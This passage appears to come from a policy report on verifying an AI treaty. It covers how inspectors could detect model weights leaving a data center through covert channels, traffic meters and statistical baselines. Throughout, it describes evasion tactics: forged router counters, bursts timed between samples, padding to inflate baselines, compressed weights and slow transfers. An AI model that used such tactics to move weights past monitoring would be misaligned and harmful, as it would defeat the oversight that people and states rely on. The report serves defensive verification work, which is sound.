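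This preparation is possible only at declared sites. At an undeclared site, inspectors would have drawings from the people they suspect, and perhaps some carrier records. They could find obvious antennas and unexplained cables, but a thorough search might take longer than the inspection lasts. Their finding should state which areas they searched and which tests they ran, because inspectors could report "no undeclared links found" after either a brief search or a thorough one.

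### Channels that a cable search would miss

Even if inspectors account for every cable, data could get out as faint radio signals, sound or electrical disturbances on a power line. These are examples of covert channels, which are ways of passing data that monitoring does not detect or identify as data. Whether such a channel matters depends mainly on its capacity. The following table gives transfer times for a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, and for 1 TB of weights.

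| Channel capacity | 70 GB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kbit/s | 3.5 years | 51 years |
| 100 kbit/s | 65 days | 2.5 years |
| 1 Mbit/s | 6.5 days | 93 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 16 hours | 9.3 days |

The main source on these channels is MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a survey published on 29 May 2026. The experiments it covers achieved rates from a few bits per second to about 17 Mbit/s, and the fastest worked over a few centimeters in a laboratory. Without countermeasures, some covert channels might be fast enough to matter during an inspection. But an operator prepared to install special hardware would probably find it easier to hide an ordinary fiber or drive away with a storage device.

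The survey proposes that inspectors tolerate single-digit kilobits per second of outbound traffic rather than try to block every bit. At 5 kbit/s, sending the raw weights of the 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years (see the table). The survey's author expects this tolerance to make the defenses much cheaper.

The reasoning uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which limits how much data a noisy channel can carry:

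C = B × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available in hertz, and S/N is the signal strength divided by the noise strength. Inspectors can reduce C by weakening the signal or adding noise. To hold a channel with a 1 GHz frequency range to 1 kbit/s, they would have to keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. The survey proposes doing this with metal enclosures, jammers and filters on power lines, backed by sensors and unannounced hardware inspections.

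MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster. In its worked example, they cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. This assumes mass production and excludes the cost of guards and inspections. Taking ten racks apart for a destructive search could alone cost tens of millions of dollars.

A treaty would need to limit leakage from the site as a whole, because leaks within the limit for each group of racks can add up. If a site had 100 groups and each leaked 5 kbit/s to the outside, the total would be 500 kbit/s, enough to send the 70 GB model in 13 days, though the outer walls would block some of that. Even 5 kbit/s is enough to leak small secrets. At that rate, ten megabytes of training code would take less than four and a half hours to send, and a 32-byte encryption key would take a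 twentieth of a second.

The survey also assumes a "covert adversary", a state that agrees to monitoring but exploits any gap it can while the risk of detection stays low. Such a state loses if it is caught once, so inspectors can keep adding imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk. This assumption seems reasonable for permanent monitoring, but it fits a challenge inspection less well, because the inspected state is already under suspicion and may be about to lose a very expensive model. It might also have an innocent explanation ready. Cankaya points out that a technical anomaly doesn't show whether cheating or a malfunction caused it. An undeclared modem in a chiller, for example, could be a secret link out of the site or a maintenance contractor's shortcut.

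Random checks are also weaker against a single hidden link than against widespread cheating. If a fraction p of devices has been tampered with and inspectors examine n of them without missing anything, MIRI gives their chance of finding at least one as:

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If 5% of servers contain a hidden transmitter, checking 59 randomly chosen servers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a single fiber is enough to send out a model, since it could carry 100 Gbit/s, 20 million times the tolerated 5 kbit/s. If that fiber is connected to one of 1,000 ports, checking 100 randomly chosen ports gives only about a 10% chance of finding it. Inspectors should therefore check every possible fiber exit and sample only where cheating would require altering many devices.

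The survey came from a three-week research sprint, and its author recommends building a prototype and having people try to defeat it before any state relies on the design. The cost of mass-produced power filters is uncertain, and the author isn't sure whether inspectors or a state hiding hardware would have the advantage in destructive searches. The author also invites challenges to the claim that the list of channels is complete. Like standing meters, the defenses would have to be installed before an inspection.

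## Metering: counting outbound data without reading it

Once inspectors have found the links out of a site, they need a true record of how much data each one carries (premise 5). Network engineers have kept such records for decades, so the technique is mature. The difficulty in a challenge inspection is that most of the counters belong to the party under suspicion.

### Byte counts, flow records and full copies

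Metering means counting the bytes or packets on each link in each time interval without reading their content. Operators also use two more intrusive kinds of record, flow records and content capture. A flow record shows how much data one machine sent to another. *RFC 7011* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exchanging these records, defines a flow as a group of packets that pass one point in the network within some period and share certain properties. These are typically the addresses of the sender and recipient, the port numbers at each end and the transport protocol. Content capture is more intrusive still because it copies the packets themselves.

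| Method | Invented example of what inspectors would get |
|---|---|
| Metering | Link 3 sent 75 GB between 14:00 and 14:05 |
| Flow records | 60 of those 75 GB went from one storage server to one address abroad |
| Content capture | A copy of all 75 GB, mostly encrypted |

Flow records would be much more useful than byte counts for finding a transfer of weights, since 60 GB going to one unfamiliar address is more suspicious than 60 GB spread over a million chatbot users. But they would also show inspectors who the operator's customers are. And a sender can route data through an intermediary, so the address in the record may not be the final destination. The software may also examine only a sample of packets, in which case its totals are estimates. (Claise and colleagues call this software a "Metering Process", a wider use of the word than the definition above.)

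### From a counter to a rate

Each port on a router keeps a running total of the bytes it has sent. *RFC 2863* (McCloghrie and Kastenholz, 2000), the internet specification for these counters, defines the total to include framing, the extra bytes that mark where each packet begins and ends. Sending a file therefore adds slightly more to the total than the size of the file, and more still if the sender has to resend lost packets.

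Management software reads the total at regular intervals, which engineers call polling. It subtracts each reading from the next and converts the difference to a rate:

rate in bits per second = 8 × (later reading − earlier reading) / seconds between readings

The following log is invented. It covers 20 minutes on a Friday afternoon for one 100 Gbit/s link.

| Time | Reading | Last counter reset | Difference | Average rate |
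|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 82,400 GB | Monday 18:30 | | |
| 14:05 | 82,475 GB | Monday 18:30 | 75 GB | 2.0 Gbit/s |
| 14:10 | 82,553 GB | Monday 18:30 | 78 GB | 2.1 Gbit/s |
| 14:15 | 45 GB | Friday 14:12 | Discarded | Unknown |
| 14:20 | 122 GB | Friday 14:12 | 77 GB | 2.1 Gbit/s |

The counter reset to zero at 14:12, so subtracting the 14:10 reading from the 14:15 reading would give a negative number. McCloghrie and Kastenholz handle this by having the router record when its counter was last interrupted. If that time has changed between two readings, the software must discard the difference. It must separately check whether the router's management system has restarted.

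An engineer planning capacity can discard one interval with little harm, but an inspector needs to know how much data could have left during it. The counter recorded 45 GB after the reset, but the link could have carried up to 1.5 TB in the two minutes before it, enough for two copies of the 626 GB version of Ergo. Inspectors should therefore log a reset as a gap with a known upper limit, never as zero. Polling every 15 seconds would lower that limit to about 190 GB. Routers also restart for ordinary reasons, so one reset proves little, but a reset just after the inspection notice would need an explanation.

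A counter also returns to zero when it passes its maximum value. A 32-bit counter does so after about 4.3 GB, which takes 34 seconds at 1 Gbit/s and a third of a second at 100 Gbit/s. Polling such a counter every five minutes would miss nearly all the traffic on a busy link. The specification requires 64-bit byte counters on ports faster than 20 Mbit/s, and these take about 47 years to reach their maximum at 100 Gbit/s. Inspectors only need to check that the software reads the 64-bit counters.

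To get the site's total egress, inspectors add up the differences for all the exit links. They should leave out ports inside the site, because the same packet may pass through several of them on its way out.

Inspectors can check for undeclared exits by comparing the data entering a router with the data leaving through its declared exits, since the two amounts should be equal. Suppose the machines inside a site send 5 Gbit/s to a border router, and its two declared exits carry 2 Gbit/s and 1 Gbit/s outward. Unless the router is discarding packets or sending some back inside, the other 2 Gbit/s is leaving through an undeclared port.

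This balance is quite precise in practice. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examined two weeks of readings from two large working networks in five-minute windows. In the network it describes in detail, incoming and outgoing traffic agreed within 0.21% for 95% of routers. For the 5 Gbit/s router above, that would be an error of about 10 Mbit/s. The counters at the two ends of a link agreed less closely, within 4% for 95% of links, partly because their clocks were only loosely synchronized and some packets were lost or still on their way.

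### Whose counter to believe

Inspectors could get a byte count from three places.

| Source | What inspectors have to trust | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's router | The router's software, the program that collects the readings and the staff who store them | The suspected party controls every step |
| The carrier's router at the far end | The telecommunications company, and its independence from the operator and the government | No carrier count exists for fiber the operator laid itself |
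| An inspector's counter on a split signal | That the device works, that it is on the right fiber and that nobody has tampered with it | It has no record of anything before its installation |

For the third source, an optical splitter sends part of the light in the fiber to the inspectors' own device. The inspected state would want proof that the device only counts data, which depends on how custody of the device is handled.

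Even an honest operator's figures can be wrong. Krentsel and colleagues describe a bug that made routers send some status messages twice. One message in each pair, at random, gave the number of packets received as zero. Network control software therefore treated the ports as faulty and stopped using them. An inspector might have mistaken the zeros for tampering.

Comparing sources helps distinguish these cases. If the operator's log shows 75 GB for a five-minute window and the carrier's shows 77 GB, the difference is within the range that Krentsel and colleagues found on ordinary links. If the carrier's log shows 700 GB, the operator's count is false or its counter is broken. If the carrier's figure is far below the operator's, packets disappeared between the two counters. The cause could be a fault or a hidden switch that diverts some of the traffic.

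On a busy link, a 4% tolerance allows for a lot of data. A 100 Gbit/s link running at capacity carries 3.75 TB in five minutes, and 4% of that is 150 GB, more than the weights of many models. Comparing longer periods should reduce the percentage error from clocks, because a one-second offset is 0.3% of five minutes but only about 0.001% of a day.

CrossCheck, a system built by Krentsel and colleagues, automates such comparisons to catch bad data before it causes network outages. It estimates the traffic on each link from the counters at both ends, the balance between traffic entering and leaving the neighboring routers, and separate measurements of demand, then chooses the value with the most support. In simulations, it raised no false alarms with up to 30% of the readings missing or corrupted. Krentsel and colleagues also prove that it can correct the counters on any single link if the rest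 of the data is right apart from normal noise.

The proof covers faults, and a dishonest operator could distort the counts much more. If it controls every router on the site, it can subtract the same 626 GB from the storage server's port, each switch along the path and the border router, and the counters will still agree. Checks among the operator's own machines make forgery more work, since one unaltered counter would expose it, but a single counter outside the operator's control is better evidence than many inside it. A carrier's counter provides that evidence only if the carrier is independent of the operator.

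The inspectors' own counter is the best reference while it is connected. It can also test the operator's router. If both give the same totals for a day, the router probably counts correctly, but that would not prove that nobody had edited its logs from before the counter was connected.

### The MIRI experiment

The most relevant published measurements of AI traffic with simple byte counters come from a small experiment that MIRI published on July 30, 2026. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested the limits on bandwidth between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart described in 2024. The aim was to distinguish training from inference, not to detect weights leaving a site.

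Copies of a model that are training together must exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights, at every step. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each group of machines holding a copy needs on the order of 10<sup>11</sup> bytes per second for this exchange. A group of 72 chips answering text requests needs about 10<sup>6</sup> bytes per second, because it can work without the other groups.

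The test system had two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 processors, connected by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. A small program on each machine read the network counters every 15 seconds. The published graphs show five-minute averages, each based on about 20 samples.

The training runs adjusted two existing language models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 3.7 billion. The inference runs generated text, images and short videos.

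| Workload | Traffic between the two nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 to 3 GB/s, averaged |
| Text generation | About 10 KB/s on average, with brief spikes |
| Image generation | Up to about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long pauses between bursts |
| Low-communication training | Mostly nothing, with spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |

Loading a model onto the machines before inference caused a brief spike above 1 MB/s, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin used as an alarm threshold. They suggest allowing for occasional bursts or looking at totals over a longer period.

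The low-communication run simulated an operator trying to evade the limit. It used DiLoCo, in which each node trains alone for many steps (500 in this run) before the nodes combine their results. This cut the total data transferred from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The spikes were still at least 150 times the threshold, so the monitor detected them.

Besides the rate alarm, Sarbakysh and Moskvin set an alarm for 2 GB transferred within an hour. They consider volume the more reliable signal. Their rate alarm depended on the traffic at the end of each 15-second sampling period, so an operator could have timed bursts to fall between samples, but those bursts would still have counted toward the hourly total. An inspectorate should use running totals, because the difference between two readings includes any burst that occurred between them.

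The experiment has considerable limitations, most of which Sarbakysh and Moskvin list. They used four processors and small models, whereas commercial inference often spreads a model over dozens of processors. They did not test research experiments, which use much of the industry's computing power, or non-AI work such as weather simulation. They left open whether reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, would stay below the limits, and whether future training methods might need even less communication than DiLoCo. They chose their thresholds partly by looking at the graphs. Their monitor covered only the main network port and the connections inside each machine, so it would have missed data sent over a management network.

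They also call their version "trivially spoofable", because the monitored party owns the machines that run the monitoring software. The operator's router in the comparison above has the same weakness, and more careful sampling would not fix it.

The experiment's main limitation for a challenge inspection is that it measured only traffic between machines inside one cluster. A forbidden training run could send 3 GB/s between its nodes and nothing out of the building, so a meter at the exit would not detect it. The experiment supports the measuring method, since cheap software and existing counters could distinguish workloads whose traffic differed by a factor of a thousand or more. It provides little evidence about egress, where a transfer of weights would mix with the traffic of all the site's users. The model-loading spike is the closest match to the inspectors' problem because it is also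 a one-way transfer of weights, but it stood out on a link that was otherwise almost idle.

### How often to report a count

Long reporting intervals can hide short transfers. Suppose a site sends a steady 2 Gbit/s, and the operator also sends the 626 GB version of Ergo in about a minute over a 100 Gbit/s link. The table shows the case where the whole transfer falls within one interval.

| Reporting interval | Normal total | Total with the transfer | Multiple of normal |
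|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15 GB | 641 GB | 43 |
| 5 minutes | 75 GB | 701 GB | 9.3 |
| 1 hour | 900 GB | 1,526 GB | 1.7 |
| 1 day | 21,600 GB | 22,226 GB | 1.03 |

One-minute totals, which match the 60-second averages in Lucid Computing's design, would make this transfer obvious, while a daily total would hide it in ordinary day-to-day variation. But shorter intervals help only if the operator sends the data quickly. If the transfer were spread evenly over the day, it would add 58 Mbit/s, or 3%, to every interval, however short.

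Recording the size and timing of individual packets can reveal what a site's users are doing, even when the content is encrypted. AI services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but leaves the length of each piece almost unchanged. According to *NetEcho* (2025), an observer can use packet lengths to estimate how much text each packet contains.

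In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing were enough to identify a conversation's topic. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. They projected that, with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the target topic, the classifiers for 17 of the models could pick out 5% to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm. They caution that real traffic might give different results, since they extrapolated from much smaller test sets.

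Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) later studied what else encrypted traffic reveals. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, they recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of request, such as summarizing or writing code, with 76.7%. When several AI agents worked on a task together, the traffic revealed the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. These are laboratory results with fairly small models. The classifier chose from a known list and received each exchange already separated from other traffic. Separating exchanges would be harder for an observer of a busy link.

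Inspectors with packet-level data could therefore learn which models a site runs and what kind of work its users do. A government might reasonably refuse that access at a site that serves its own ministries.

The same study offers the best support for coarse reporting. Pouryousef and colleagues tested how well different features of a response identified the model. Burst sizes (a burst is a run of packets in one direction) gave about 87% accuracy, compared with about 23% for the response's total volume and 10% for guessing. Most of the revealing detail is in the pattern, which a byte total discards. A five-minute total for a whole site also mixes the responses of many users, so it should reveal even less about any one of them. This last point is an inference, because the study measured individual exchanges, and it would not hold at night if only one user were active on the link.

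Traffic totals still reveal some business information. A rival could use them to see how fast a service was growing, or when a military customer suddenly became busy. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say bandwidth reports protect privacy, but add that the reports could reveal some information about the models in use, depending on who sees them.

The meter could limit this by storing fine-grained counts under seal and releasing only aggregated figures, such as five-minute totals for all exits combined. If a total looked unusual, the parties could agree to open the detailed record for that period alone. The meter could also round its running total to the nearest 10 GB. The difference between any two readings would then be off by at most 10 GB, so rounding could not hide a 626 GB transfer, however slow. Nobody has tested such an arrangement in an inspection.

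Operators can also disguise the traffic pattern themselves. OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random padding to streamed answers after McDonald and Bar Or reported their findings. In the researchers' test, padding reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Inserting dummy packets also gave partial protection, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Stronger methods send packets of uniform size at a constant rate.

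These defenses would make metering less useful. A byte counter can't distinguish padding from data, so an operator that normally sent large amounts of padding could replace some of it with weights without changing the total. A treaty that relied on byte counts would have to limit padding at the exits, or have operators remove it before the traffic reached the meter.

Releasing each outbound data total a few hours late would keep inspectors from following the site's activity in real time, but they could still raise a suspicious total while on site. If the delay were several weeks, they would not learn about a suspicious transfer until after they had gone home.

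## Normal traffic, and whether a transfer of weights stands out

Even if inspectors find every link out of a site and count the traffic correctly, they still have to decide whether a day's total of, say, 1.5 TB includes a copy of a model (premise 6). They would compare the total with the baseline, the record of what the site normally sends. 1.5 TB would be three times the usual daily amount at some sites and a few minutes' worth of traffic at others.

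AI companies do not usually publish the outbound traffic of individual data centers, so the baselines below combine published estimates, researchers' measurements from the user's end, and assumptions. Any of these baselines could be several times too high or too low.

### What a site sends on an ordinary day

A closed training site, which builds models and serves no customers, should send out the least data, since most of its traffic stays inside the building. Its outbound traffic is mostly system logs, progress reports and the screens of engineers who work remotely. An average of 50 Mbit/s, or 540 GB a day, is a generous assumption, and a careful operator could probably manage with much less.

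At a site that serves text, the total depends more on how the text is packaged than on the text itself. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that a token takes two bytes after reasonable compression. But services that stream their answers often send each token in its own message, with labels for the request, the model and the time. Cankaya and colleagues put this packaging at about 200 bytes per token. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) reports 398 to 440 bytes per token for streamed answers, in tests for the mobile-network standards body 3GPP.

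Informal estimates from early 2026 put OpenAI's text output at about 500 billion tokens a day, or 1 TB at two bytes per token. They extrapolate from the traffic of a smaller service, so they are little better than guesses. The table shows how large the same text would be if it were packaged in different ways.

| Bytes per token | Outbound data per day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 TB | 93 Mbit/s |
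| 200 | 100 TB | 9.3 Gbit/s |
| 400 | 200 TB | 18.5 Gbit/s |

Sending out a 1 TB model would double the outbound traffic in the top row and add half a percent to that in the bottom row. These totals are for a whole company, which would divide the traffic among many sites.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single very large site would send at most about 40 GB per second, or 1 TB every 25 seconds. They assume 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second continuously, with one token per message. Smaller services send far less. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) reports that a question and its answer together averaged 7,593 bytes in measurements of several open models. At that size, 100 million exchanges a day would total 760 GB, or an average of 70 Mbit/s, including the incoming questions.

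Images are much larger. Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with models from three providers and found that text moves far less data than images do. In Bouazizi's data, the response to a request for an image was about 13,000 times larger than the request. If an image takes up 1.4 MB, a site that generates 10 million a day sends 14 TB, an average of 1.3 Gbit/s. (The 1.4 MB is an assumption, but it is close to what the peak traffic in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment implies.)

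Video traffic can be mostly outbound or mostly inbound. A site that generates clips sends large files, though each clip takes so much computation that the site may not send many. When users asked a model about a recorded video, they uploaded roughly 300 times as much data as they received, according to Bouazizi. A site that mainly analyzes video could therefore have very busy links but send little data out, so inspectors need to measure traffic in each direction separately.

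### Sites that train together

Some companies train a single model at several sites because one location cannot supply enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, and notes that the distances between the data centers are not public. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) says the practice is increasingly common. Google DeepMind (2026) says it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. It considers this speed fairly achievable with data centers' existing internet connections.

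In the simplest form of joint training, every site holds a full copy of the model and exchanges gradients with the others after each step. Each weight has one gradient value, so a full exchange is as large as the model in the same number format. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that one exchange for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, is 1.342 TB in 16-bit form.

They consider ten seconds a reasonable order of magnitude for a training step. At that pace, two sites that made a full exchange at every step would each send 1.342 TB of data 8,640 times a day, which would require links of more than 1 Tbit/s. One extra transfer of the weights, also 1.342 TB, would raise the daily total by about 0.01%.

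Most operators would not pay for links that fast between distant sites, so they use methods that communicate less. In a rough estimate for a model the size of Meta's largest Llama, Scher and Thiergart assumed that sites could exchange 100 times less data each time, and 100 times less often, which leaves 8.12 GB every 620 seconds. That is still 1.1 TB a day, more than the 812 GB that the model's weights take up in 16-bit form. They call the assumed reduction a large source of error.

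*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) gives more detailed figures. The Google team developed a version of the low-communication method DiLoCo in which a site can drop out without stopping the others. They simulated two data centers jointly training a 5-billion-parameter model, with one second of computation per step, and calculated how fast the link between the sites would have to be for them to spend 90% of their time computing. The last column shows how long a link of that speed would take to carry the model's weights, which are 10 GB in 16-bit form.

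| Training method | Link speed needed | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full exchange at every step | 104 Gbit/s | 0.8 seconds |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.7 Gbit/s | 47 seconds |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit values | 0.43 Gbit/s | 3 minutes |

Low-communication training reduces the traffic between sites by a factor of 60 to 240, but the link it still needs could carry the whole model within minutes. Sites that divide a model into consecutive stages, instead of each holding a full copy, also send less. According to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026), the intermediate results that pass between stages are typically much smaller than a full synchronization. To work out a site's normal traffic, inspectors therefore need to know how the operator has divided the run as well as the size of the model.

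Joint training also involves real transfers of weights. When a group of machines rejoins a run after a long failure, a healthy group sends it a copy of the current weights and optimizer state. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo Team, a new copy in ordinary training needs three numbers for each of the model's parameters, which for DeepSeek-R1 would be about 4 TB at two bytes per number. An operator that copies each checkpoint to a second site also routinely sends weights out. At such sites inspectors would already know that weights had left, and would have to find out where they went and whether the treaty allowed the model.

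### A measure of detectability

Whether a transfer is visible depends on its size and on how much the site's traffic normally varies. A simple measure is:

D = V / σ

V is the extra volume sent during some period. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the site's total over periods of the same length, which measures how far the total usually is from its average. D is the size of the transfer in standard deviations. The table gives D for two invented sites that each send an extra 1 TB in one day.

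| | Quiet site | Busy site |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 50 Mbit/s | 5 Gbit/s |
| Average daily total | 540 GB | 54 TB |
| Daily variation (σ) as a rate | 10 Mbit/s | 0.5 Gbit/s |
| Daily variation (σ) as a volume | 108 GB | 5.4 TB |
| D for a 1 TB transfer | About 9 | About 0.2 |

The busy site's traffic is proportionally steadier, varying by 10% of its average compared with 20% at the quiet site. But its average is so large that this 10% is more than five times the size of the model, so a transfer of the weights would not stand out.

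Suppose inspectors set an alarm to go off when a day's total is more than three standard deviations above average, and daily totals follow a bell curve. A false alarm would then occur on about one day in 740. At the quiet site, the transfer would almost certainly trigger the alarm. At the busy site, the chance of an alarm would rise from 0.13% on an ordinary day to 0.24% on the day of the transfer. If inspectors had thought there was a 20% chance of a transfer that day, an alarm should raise their estimate to only about 31%, and the absence of an alarm should leave it almost unchanged.

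Five-minute totals help detect a fast transfer at the busy site. The site normally sends 188 GB in five minutes. If that total has a standard deviation of 38 GB, sending an extra 1 TB within five minutes would put it 27 standard deviations above average. To avoid an alarm, the operator would have to spread the transfer over many hours.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation treats ordinary traffic as random variation around a fixed average, with each day independent of the others. Real traffic often behaves differently.

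A real service's daily traffic varies more than it would if users acted independently, because they start work at the same hour, take the same holidays and all arrive at once when a competitor's service fails. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* gives a standard deviation of 369 bytes for the size of an exchange. If a site handled exactly 100 million exchanges a day and their sizes varied independently, the daily total of 760 GB would have a standard deviation of less than 4 MB. An inspectorate should therefore take σ from the site's own records rather than calculate it from the behavior of single users. Theory is unreliable even for short periods, since Nguyen and colleagues found that real bursts of packets vary much more than simple models with a constant flow of tokens predict.

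Average traffic also changes over time. By informal counts, the number of tokens that Google processed each month doubled between May and July 2025. If traffic at the busy site grew that fast, its average would rise within a month from 54 TB a day to 76 TB a day. Inspectors who used a month-old baseline would then see an excess of four standard deviations at a site where nothing unusual had happened. They can correct for steady growth and for the difference between weekdays and weekends, but the correction adds error.

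High-traffic days also tend to come in runs. If days are independent, the standard deviation of an n-day total is σ√n, so it grows more slowly than the total itself. Suppose instead that each day's departure from the average has a correlation of ρ with the previous day's. Over a long period, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is then larger than in the independent case by a factor of about:

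(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 9, so the standard deviation triples and D falls to a third. Adding up many days of traffic is therefore much less effective for finding a slow transfer than the independent case suggests.

Extreme days may be more common than a bell curve predicts. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability of a total at least k standard deviations above average to:

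1 / (1 + k²)

For three standard deviations, that is 10%, compared with 0.13% for the bell curve. Even the quiet site's nine standard deviations could in principle occur on about one ordinary day in 87. Real traffic probably reaches such extremes less often, but only a long record can show how often. If a site's daily traffic has never reached twice its average in two years of records, a day at three times the average is strong evidence that something unusual happened.

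A short baseline weakens the test further, because it makes the estimate of the standard deviation less reliable. With only five days of records, inspectors who want the same false-alarm rate must raise their threshold from three standard deviations to about seven, even if traffic follows a bell curve. At a site without standing meters, they might have only a few days of records, all from after the operator learned of the inspection.

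### Slow transfers and smaller files

An operator can lower D by sending the data slowly or by making the files smaller. Models in everyday use are often compressed to as little as a quarter of their original size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports shrinking a 1.5-billion-parameter model by a factor of 16 with little loss of performance. The table shows D at the quiet site for a 1 TB model at full size, a quarter and a sixteenth, assuming that days are independent and inspectors look at the total for the whole transfer.

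| Volume sent | In 1 day | Over 5 days | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 9.3 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 250 GB | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 63 GB | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Only the top row contains values above three. At a site that sends 540 GB a day, a normal outbound volume is therefore good evidence that no one hastily transferred an uncompressed model, but weak evidence that no one made a more careful transfer.

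The slowest timetable in the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves five days between the notice and the inspectors' access. An operator that waits for the notice can make the transfers in the right-hand column only if it keeps sending while inspectors are in the building. An operator that starts earlier can take as long as it likes, but it has to act before it knows whether anyone suspects it.

Slow transfers also leave more time for someone to notice by other means. Brown and colleagues, who study theft by outside hackers, assume that the defenders have a fixed probability p of detecting the transfer each day. The chance that a transfer lasting T days goes undetected is then:

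(1 − p)<sup>T</sup>

With an assumed 5% chance of detection each day, a 30-day transfer would go undetected 21% of the time. The formula fits less well when the operator itself is transferring the weights, because its security staff may be helping. Detection would then depend on outsiders or on an employee who decides to report the transfer.

The 16-fold reduction might not apply in full to the files an operator holds. The default download of Amazon's Ergo, for example, is already compressed, so it has less room to shrink. The result also comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it may not hold for one several hundred times larger. Still, inspectors should set their thresholds for the smallest copy that would be useful to a recipient, because a threshold based on the size of a full training checkpoint would miss nearly every transfer worth making.

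A transfer is much harder to hide at a site with less traffic. If the site averaged 5 Mbit/s with a daily variation of 1 Mbit/s, σ would be 10.8 GB, and even the 63 GB version sent in one day would be almost six standard deviations above average. Reducing a site's legitimate traffic therefore improves the test more than refining the statistics in any way.

### A baseline inflated in advance

An operator can also use padding to raise the baseline long before an inspection. A closed training site could send 1 TB of meaningless data abroad every day for a year, then replace one day's padding with weights, which would make V zero. The operator could also vary the amount of padding from day to day to increase σ.

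Inspectors can respond by asking what the traffic is for. A company that serves no customers from a site would struggle to explain why it sends 1 TB a day, and standing meters would show when the filler began if they were already running. An unexplained baseline does not prove that weights have left, but the inspected state has a duty to help clear up the suspicion, and saying that the site has always sent this much would not do that.

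At a site with customers, inspectors could compare the operator's sales with its traffic. If the operator reports 100 billion tokens a day in streamed answers, its daily outbound traffic should be between 20 TB (at 200 bytes per token) and 44 TB (at 440). The 24 TB difference leaves room for many copies of a model. To narrow the range, inspectors could buy access to the service as ordinary customers and measure how many bytes arrive per token, much as Bouazizi did. The operator would have to separately report any customers who use a different message format.

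Both sides would also have to count bytes the same way, because packet overhead can be much larger than the content of a small message. In Bouazizi's test of a personal assistant program, messages on one local connection averaged 144 bytes of content per task, but 3,817 bytes when measured at the network level. An inspector who compared a company's application logs directly with a byte counter could mistake the difference for a hidden transfer.

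At an undeclared site with no meters, inspectors would have to take the baseline from the operator's own logs and whatever carrier records they could get.

### Innocent surges and false alarms

Many harmless events can push a site's traffic far above normal. A new product may attract more users than the operator expected. When another data center fails, its users may be redirected to the inspected site. A 50% increase at the busy site would add 27 TB in a day. The inspection itself could cause a surge, as staff send documents to lawyers and headquarters asks for copies of everything the inspectors want to see.

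Some legitimate outbound traffic consists of model weights. An operator that releases a new model has to copy it to every site that will serve it, and a company that publishes an open model uploads it for anyone to download. These transfers would match a forbidden one in volume and differ only in which model was sent and where it went.

More frequent checks bring more false alarms. A meter that checks five-minute totals makes 288 comparisons a day. If traffic followed a bell curve and the threshold were three standard deviations above the mean, one site would produce a false alarm about every two and a half days. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations would reduce this to about one every 33 years, but it would also let larger transfers pass. Real traffic doesn't follow a bell curve closely, so inspectors would do better to set the threshold from past records, at a level the site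 exceeded perhaps once a year.

Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifying side treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But if inspectors accepted every excuse, a cheater could dismiss any anomaly as a malfunction. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms, and agreeing on a series of steps that ends with deciding whether an anomaly was an error or malicious.

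After a volume alarm, inspectors could first ask the operator for an explanation and a supporting record from another source. If the explanation were that a sister site had failed, for example, that site's meters should show a drop at the same time. Inspectors could then ask for flow records covering only the unusual period and, if those did not settle the matter, for a check of the content. An alarm would justify each of these requests, but it would not be a finding of guilt.

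### Destinations and the balance of traffic

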